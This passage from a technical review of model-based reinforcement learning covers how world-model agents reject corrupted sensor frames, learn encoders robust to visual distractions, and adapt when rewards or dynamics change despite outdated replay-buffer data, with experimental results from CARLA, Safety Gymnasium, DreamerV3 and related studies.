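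In CARLA's four-lane task, Zollicoffer and colleagues varied the strength of the corruption and the share of frames affected. Frame rejection scored highest for every type of corruption, ahead of the unmodified agent, a standard image filter and HRSSM, a version of the RSSM designed to leave out irrelevant detail. For all the methods, corrupting more frames did more harm than corrupting each frame more strongly. This makes sense for frame rejection, which can skip a bad frame but needs an occasional good one to correct its prediction.

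The supplement compares two other ways of deciding when to reject a frame, one using the Bayesian surprise and the other using a classifier trained on 200,000 images, with and without random noise. The table gives average driving scores when 75% or 87.5% of the frames were corrupted.

| Corruption | Classifier, 75% | Surprise, 75% | Classifier, 87.5% | Surprise, 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 572 | 242 | 391 | 164 |
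| Occlusion | 484 | 276 | 229 | 258 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 | −439 | −18 |
| Jitter | −466 | 72 | −1,237 | 39 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 | −717 | 55 |

The classifier did much better with the noise it had trained on and much worse with glare, jitter and colour fringes. Surprise never did very well, but it avoided the classifier's worst scores. This supports using the world model to detect faults that nobody anticipated. However, the scores varied greatly, and the standard deviations for surprise were usually larger than the averages.

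### Corrupted input to a video model

Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied frame rejection to Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a diffusion model that continues a given video. This model has no prior and posterior to compare, so they generated the next frame from each input frame alone and used the squared difference between the two frames as the rejection score. To clean a suspicious frame, they added some noise to its encoding and let the diffusion network remove it.

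The test used one video, in which a robot arm pours liquid into a glass, with 75% of the input corrupted. With rejection, the average score rose from 0.755 to 0.810 on a scale that combines eight measures of visual quality and consistency. Scores for the five types of corruption ranged from 0.719 (jitter) to 0.787 (occlusion) without rejection, and from 0.808 to 0.812 with it. The narrower range suggests that the procedure removed most of the corruption's effect, at least in this video.

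These measures give higher scores to sharp, smooth videos whose background and main objects stay consistent. If the arm had unexpectedly spilled the liquid, a continuation without the spill might have scored as well as one with it.

### Tests that could reveal an ignored pedestrian

In most of the experiments, the surprising data came from an artificial fault, so discarding them was almost always right. These tests measure how much it helps to ignore false observations, but they provide very little evidence about the harm done when a true observation is ignored.

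The CARLA runs with no failed sensors are a better test of whether WISER often discards useful observations, because if it does, its score there should fall below the ordinary agent's. But the test could still miss this problem, since the agent had trained on this traffic, other vehicles appear in several of the inputs, and an average score could hide a rare collision.

Among the main tests, the button task in Safety Gymnasium has the best chance of revealing the mistake. The agent has to press the right button while avoiding four hazards and four moving obstacles called gremlins. It incurs a cost for touching a gremlin, so ignoring one could affect the results. In the first level of the goal tasks, by contrast, Safety Gymnasium counts no cost for the one vase, and the hazards don't move. Even the button task is a weak test, because the three views overlap and the gremlins are familiar. The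 paper also plots the ratio of score to cost, which stays the same if an agent doubles both its score and its number of contacts.

A small experiment in the survival game Crafter comes closest to the pedestrian example. Zollicoffer and colleagues gave the agent six representations of the game, including a map of dangers. In one scenario, a yellow blob attacked the agent although the danger map showed nothing there. In another, some cows behaved like zombies. WISER's selection raised the average score in both. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent could score more by behaving predictably elsewhere and still walk into the blob. Recording how often the enemies hurt the agent, and which representations it had discarded at the time, would show whether it ignored real danger.

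Another experiment placed a blockade on the road, a real event that the driving agent hadn't trained on. The unmodified agent failed every time. With a fixed response, such as pulling over, it failed in 63% of cases, because the unfamiliar scene disrupted the latent state it needed for the manoeuvre. Adding frame rejection reduced failures to 8% and raised the average score from 266 to 390. So ignoring an accurate observation can sometimes be safe, if something else has already determined what the car should do. The experiment can't show whether the agent would have noticed the blockade by itself.

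This result suggests that rejection would work better if high surprise also triggered a cautious response, such as slowing down, while the surprising frame stayed out of the latent state. In the pedestrian example, the car would then brake even if it had rejected the camera input. It would also do some needless braking whenever the camera failed.

A direct test would keep every sensor working and place a pedestrian where only one sensor can see them. A matching set of runs would insert the same image with no pedestrian present. Counting collisions in the first set and needless stops in the second would measure how often the model ignores a real pedestrian and how often it reacts to a false one.

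### Training the encoder to ignore visual changes

Another approach is to prevent harmless visual changes from causing surprise. Park and colleagues' VIGOR trains a world model to give the same latent for a plain image and a distorted version of it, so the model doesn't have to reject observations when it runs.

In each training batch, every image gets a small random shift, and half of the images are then also blended with an unrelated photograph. For TD-MPC2, the prediction loss is

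$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}} = \lVert d(z_t^{m}, a_t) - \mathrm{sg}(z_{t+1}^{w}) \rVert^2$$

where $z_t^m$ comes from the mixed batch, $d$ is the dynamics network and $z_{t+1}^w$ is the latent of the next image with only the small shift. A blended image therefore has to lead to the same prediction as an ordinary one. A second loss pulls the latents of the shifted and blended versions of the same frame together.

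VIGOR raised DreamerV3's average score under unseen distractions from 635 to 768 on the six control tasks and from 64 to 98 on four robot-arm tasks. Most of the robot-arm gain came from the door-opening task, where the score rose from 35 to 175. The score for lifting a cube fell from 24 to 13. VIGOR also raised TD-MPC2's average on the robot-arm tasks from 40 to 132.

The prediction loss mattered most when the distractions were severe. Without it, TD-MPC2 scored only 46% of VIGOR's full score on two of the robot-arm tasks, compared with 88% without the loss that aligns the latents. Stronger distortion during training wasn't always better. When Park and colleagues applied only the strong distortion, and to every image, the score on two control tasks was 48% of VIGOR's.

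If the training succeeds, a scene with a new background colour or a moving light produces nearly the same latent as the ordinary scene, so it causes little extra surprise. Park and colleagues measured task scores rather than surprise. However, in their two-dimensional plots of latent states, VIGOR's rollouts from plain and distorted images stay close together, while those of TD-MPC2 without VIGOR scatter or drift apart.

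All the methods tested, including VIGOR, did much worse when the camera rotated, because rotation changes the shapes and positions of objects in the image. The VIGOR paper also leaves changes in the dynamics or the task to future work, so a slippery road would still contradict the model's predictions. VIGOR also can't recover information that a fault has destroyed. If glare turns the whole frame white, the frame contains no information about where the other cars are, and rejecting it makes more sense.

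VIGOR should still register a clearly visible pedestrian as surprising, because a person on the road changes more than the scene's appearance. It has no rule that favours the expected latent, so information from the camera can reach the policy. But the designer has to decide in advance which visual changes are harmless, and some small changes matter a great deal, such as a traffic light turning red. Blending photographs into the training images also teaches the encoder to ignore faint, unrelated shapes, and a pedestrian in fog may look much like such a shape. Testing VIGOR with faint but real obstacles would show whether it has learned to ignore them too.

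## Relearning after a change when old experience is still in memory

If someone removes the key from the drawer for good, every earlier record of the key in the drawer becomes misleading. An agent that trains from a replay buffer keeps learning from those records, so its predictions can stay wrong long after it has seen the change. But deleting the whole buffer makes the agent forget places that haven't changed. Since 2023, researchers have solved both problems for rewards that change in one part of a small simulated task. They have also made progress on changed dynamics, but no method reliably determines whether the agent will need the old data again.

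### The LoCA experiments

A driver who hears that a bridge has closed can choose another route from anywhere in town, without first driving to the bridge from every street. Neuroscientists use similar situations to test whether people and animals plan with a model of their surroundings. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned this into a test for reinforcement learning called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified it to the following steps:

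1. The environment has two targets, T1 with a reward of 4 and T2 with a reward of 2. The agent trains everywhere and learns to go to T1 from most places.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. From now on, every training episode starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent can't leave, so it experiences the new reward and nothing else.
3. At intervals, the researchers pause training and test the agent from starting points all over the environment. It should now go to T2 from most places, although it hasn't seen T2 since the change.

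The original version instead measured how much extra training the agent needed once it could explore everywhere again. In a small grid world, an agent that learned a table of transitions and rewards, and replanned fully at every step, needed none. An agent with the same kind of model but a weaker planner, which updated only the value of the agent's current position, did need extra training. MuZero also needed it, in a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Having a model is therefore not enough to avoid extra training if the planner doesn't update the values of places the agent hasn't revisited.

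Wan and colleagues tested DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet, which plans inside an RSSM at each step. The task was to move a simulated two-jointed arm to targets. Both learned the original task from images but failed after the change. When DreamerV2 kept its whole buffer, its predicted reward for T1 stayed too high, and it still performed poorly even after it could train everywhere again. When the researchers cleared the buffer at the change, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong.

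### Why keeping or deleting everything fails

Suppose the buffer contains 9,000 old transitions in which T1 gave a reward of 4 and 1,000 new ones in which it gave 1. If nothing in the agent's observations distinguishes the old from the new, a reward head trained with squared error learns the average:

$$\frac{9{,}000 \times 4 + 1{,}000 \times 1}{10{,}000} = 3.7$$

T1 has never given a reward of 3.7. A head that outputs a distribution over rewards, as DreamerV3's does, can learn a 90% chance of 4 and a 10% chance of 1. Both rewards did occur, but the distribution represents T1's reward as random, whereas T1 now always gives 1. The distribution also doesn't improve the agent's decisions, because DreamerV3 trains its policy on the mean, which is still 3.7. If the buffer keeps everything, T1 will look better than T2 until the agent has collected 18,000 new transitions, when T1's average reward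 falls to 2.

The same thing happens to dynamics, because the training loss teaches the model to predict each event with the frequency it has in the buffer. If the buffer holds 9,000 records of a key in the drawer and 1,000 of an empty drawer, 90% of the imagined drawers would contain a key. Ensemble disagreement probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because networks trained on the same buffer should all learn the same mixture.

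A recurrent model can avoid mixing the old and new rules if its memory indicates which ones apply. For example, a few slow steps can reveal that a robot's motors are weak. But in the arm task, the observations on the way to T1 don't indicate that the reward has changed.

Deleting the old data fails because one network makes the predictions for every place. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts a reward of $b + w$ for T1 and $b$ for T2. Before the change, $b = 2$ and $w = 2$, so it correctly predicts 4 for T1 and 2 for T2. If the model then trains only on T1's new reward of 1, gradient descent lowers both weights by 1.5. The prediction for T1 is now correct, but the prediction for T2 has fallen to 0.5, so the agent still prefers T1. In a large network, training on one place can distort the predictions for other places that share its weights in the same way.

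Clearing the buffer also removes the starting points for Dreamer's imagined trajectories. If the buffer contains only states from the zone around T1, Dreamer no longer trains the policy anywhere else.

### Forgetting only the records that new data replace

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposed deleting old records only if they are close to new ones. The method, LoFo, first lets the agent act at random and trains a small network to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. When a new record arrives, LoFo finds stored records with similar codes. If there are already enough of them, it deletes the oldest.

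Suppose LoFo keeps at most 100 records near T1, all from before the change. Each new record then replaces an old one, so the average reward falls below 2 after 67 new records rather than 18,000. Records of T2 stay in the buffer because the agent adds no new records near them.

With LoFo, both DreamerV2 and PlaNet adapted to the new reward in the arm task and achieved nearly the best possible scores. DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1, and it kept its prediction for T2. With a large ordinary buffer, its prediction for T1 was about 2.5, which is the average of the old and new rewards and still higher than the reward for T2. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 predicted T1 correctly but forgot T2. In the hill-climbing task, with a simpler agent, LoFo stored about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

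These results cover only changes in reward, in short tasks that can be explored with random actions. In the arm task, the agent needs about 25 actions to reach a target. The Dreamer version of LoFo also wouldn't fully remove contradictory dynamics. Because Dreamer trains on sequences, LoFo marks an old reward as unusable but can leave the surrounding frames in the training data. If a door near T1 jammed, some old sequences would still show it opening.

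*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) reports faster adaptation when the model has several reward heads. The agent groups states by reward, which in these tasks produces one head for T1, one for T2 and one for all other states. When a reward looks anomalous, the agent clears the records for that group and retrains only that group's head. Because T2 has its own head, retraining another head can't accidentally change T2's predicted reward.

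Alver and colleagues found similar results when they tested noisy rewards and when they made the zone around T1 slippery. But in the version they used with Dreamer, the dynamics network stays fixed after the change, so it can't have learned about the slipping. The agent could succeed anyway because the best plan from most places was to go to T2, where the floor hadn't changed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) similarly argues that LoCA's local reward change is too narrow a test of whether an agent can revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones.

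### When the dynamics change

A change such as a weakened motor affects the robot everywhere, so deleting only nearby records is less useful. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) compares ways of choosing data for DreamerV3 as it controls a simulated two-legged walker. One agent trained on all its experience and another on only the latest 10,000 transitions, or about 20 episodes. A third used a buffer in the style of WMAR, an earlier method that combines recent data with a varied sample of older data. The table gives each agent's average score over the 90,000 frames after the change, across five runs.

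| Change | All data | Recent data | WMAR-style buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength, switching on and off | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Training only on recent data helped after the permanent changes but hurt when the original motor strength kept returning or nothing changed. The score of 481 from training on all data doesn't show that the agent had learned to walk with both strengths, because an agent that scored 936 with normal motors and 177 with weak ones would average about 557 if it spent equal time with each.

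Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simplified problem, in which the model has to estimate a single number. Using only a recent window reduces the squared error by

$$M^2\,(\rho^2 - r^2) \;-\; \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{w} - \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)$$

where $M$ is the size of the change, $\sigma$ is the noise in each record, and $\rho$ and $r$ are the shares of outdated records in the full buffer of $N$ and in the window of $w$. In the T1 example, $M = 3$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.9$. A window of the 1,000 newest records contains no outdated ones, so with a noise of 1 the gain is 7.29 − 0.0009. The first term is the squared error of predicting 3.7 instead of 1, and the second is the small cost of having fewer records.

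By this formula, forgetting would be worthwhile for any change in reward larger than about 0.03. The walker needed a much bigger change before forgetting helped. Forgetting still hurt when its motors fell to 60% of their strength, and helped only at 50%. This is probably because a world model has to estimate far more than one number, and old data remain useful for many of those estimates, such as how the sensor readings relate to one another.

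A permanent window also discards useful new data. In a separate set of runs at half strength, an agent that cleared its buffer once at the change and then kept everything scored 425, compared with 288 with the permanent window and 220 with all data kept. But when the original strength kept returning, clearing once did worse than keeping all data, scoring 312 compared with 487.

Models other than neural networks can have the same problem. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to data, to control a pendulum whose motor weakened. The model that used all past data stayed biased towards the old dynamics and failed to adapt, while versions with a sliding window of recent data or regular resets recovered.

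Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, discarded old experience when a detector signaled a change. A CUSUM detector monitors DreamerV3's dynamics loss, and an alarm cuts the replay buffer to its latest 10,000 transitions. When gravity doubled, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in all three runs, with no false alarms beforehand. In tests that triggered the cut exactly when gravity changed, the walker's average score was later 459, compared with 256 when it kept all data. Replacing the dynamics network with an untrained one later worked almost as well (441), but the average score in the first 30,000 frames was 171, compared with 323 for cutting the buffer.

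When gravity rose by only 50%, however, the agent that kept its old data recovered to about 900, while the one that forgot it reached only about 716. Detecting a change is therefore easier than deciding whether to keep or forget old data. Yang and colleagues tried to make that decision based on how strongly the joints responded to commands. Their rule picked the better option in 19 of 24 recorded histories, but in only three of the five where the motors had permanently dropped to half strength. They also applied the rule to each history after the fact, with thresholds based on the same kind of robot.

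An agent that has to decide at the time whether a change is permanent has a harder problem, because permanent and temporary changes can produce identical data until the old conditions return. The agent needs some prior knowledge of how often changes reverse, or it has to keep the old data in case this one does.

### Correcting a frozen model

Another solution is to leave the old model unchanged and learn only the difference. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, did this with ReDRAW, which is similar to DreamerV3 but has no recurrent memory. They trained the model in simulation, froze it, and trained a small network on data from the changed environment. The small network adds a correction $\hat e$ to the frozen model's scores $\hat u$ for the next latent codes:

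$$p(\hat z_t) = \text{softmax}(\hat u_t + \hat e_t)$$

Suppose the frozen model scores "door opens" at 2 and "door stays shut" at 0, which gives the door an 88% chance of opening. If someone changes the lock, adding a correction of −4 to the first score lowers that chance to 12%. The correction can be trained on new data alone, without the old records that contradict it, because the frozen weights keep the old knowledge. Removing the correction restores the old prediction.

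In four simulated control tasks, Lanier and colleagues adapted the model with 40,000 steps of expert behaviour under changed physics, such as wind or reversed controls. Conventional fine-tuning, including fine-tuning DreamerV3, sometimes helped at first but eventually overfitted to the small dataset. ReDRAW kept its high scores through three million updates. On a small wheeled robot with reversed controls, ReDRAW was the only tested method to complete laps, after training on about 17 minutes of real driving.

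ReDRAW assumes that the reward hasn't changed and that the current observation contains everything needed to predict the next one. Lanier and colleagues also expect a small correction to work mainly for conceptually simple changes. Reversing the controls is a large change that follows a single rule, whereas putting a different new lock on every door in a house would require many separate corrections.

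Newer methods need much less data. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026), Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues used a feature-predicting model to have a robot arm push a box to a marked place. With a hidden weight in the box, the frozen model's success rate fell from 86.7% to zero. Corrections inside the model and at its output, learned from three episodes totalling 24 frames, raised it to 90%. With a cloth under half the track, such corrections raised success from 3.3% to 100%. Fine-tuning the whole predictor also reached 100% with the cloth, but only 20% with the weight.

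Their simulated tests also show that a lower prediction error doesn't mean the model has learned the change. A correction trained on the ordinary box reduced the error 95% as much as one trained on the weighted box for the side camera, and 72% as much for the wrist camera. But when handling the weighted box, the robot succeeded in only 6% of attempts with the ordinary-box correction, compared with 72% with the weighted-box correction. Using the weighted-box correction with the ordinary box lowered success from about 85% to 54%. Freezing the original model makes this reversible, but the robot still needs a signal for when to switch the correction off.

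Some methods avoid that decision by starting over in each episode. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates parts of a feature-predicting model after each transition, while *Sandwich-Residuals* (Soni, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model frozen and trains small corrections around it. Both use only the five latest transitions and discard what they learned when the episode ends. In a maze where the agent's joints had 50 times the normal damping, the corrections raised success from 46% to 66%. When the agent's body was ten times as dense, they raised it only from 38% to 40%. Resetting prevents outdated experience from building up, but the agent has to relearn a lasting change in every episode.

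Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained another network to produce the corrections from a few seconds of new data. This was faster than learning the corrections by gradient descent and gave better results, but the new environment has to come from a family of environments the system trained on.

### Learning a sequence of tasks

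Research on continual learning usually aims instead to learn new tasks without losing old ones. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 on six Atari games in sequence. They split its buffer equally between recent experience and a random sample of everything seen so far. This substantially reduced forgetting compared with an ordinary buffer of the same total size.

Records of Boxing and Seaquest don't contradict each other, because the model can identify the game from the screen. In a LoCA test, the same buffer could keep T1 wrongly ranked above T2. If the recent half contained only T1's new reward of 1 and the long-term half still averaged 3.7, the model would learn a reward of 2.35 for T1, which is still more than T2's reward of 2.

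A model that never forgets can have the same problem. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fit a shallow model to all the experience so far and prove a limit on its accumulated error. It outperformed deep world models on a sequence of tasks. But the tasks share a dynamics model and differ in their reward functions, which the planner receives. If the dynamics changed, the best fit to all past data would again be a mixture of the old and new dynamics.

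A policy can stop working even when the world model is still accurate. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in turn and kept all the data. By the end, the agent had lost much of its skill at one task in all three runs, although the reward head could still distinguish success from failure on that task as well as before. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor in imagination. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning didn't reliably restore the skill in any run, but training the actor to imitate the imagined trajectories with the highest predicted scores restored it in all three.

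Doing this regularly during training preserved all four tasks in every run, while ordinary replay never did. The experiments were small, and the rules of each task did not change. After a change like the one at T1, the predicted scores would be useful only if the reward head had already learned the new reward. If it still predicted 3.7, imitating the highest-scoring trajectories would train the actor to keep going to T1.
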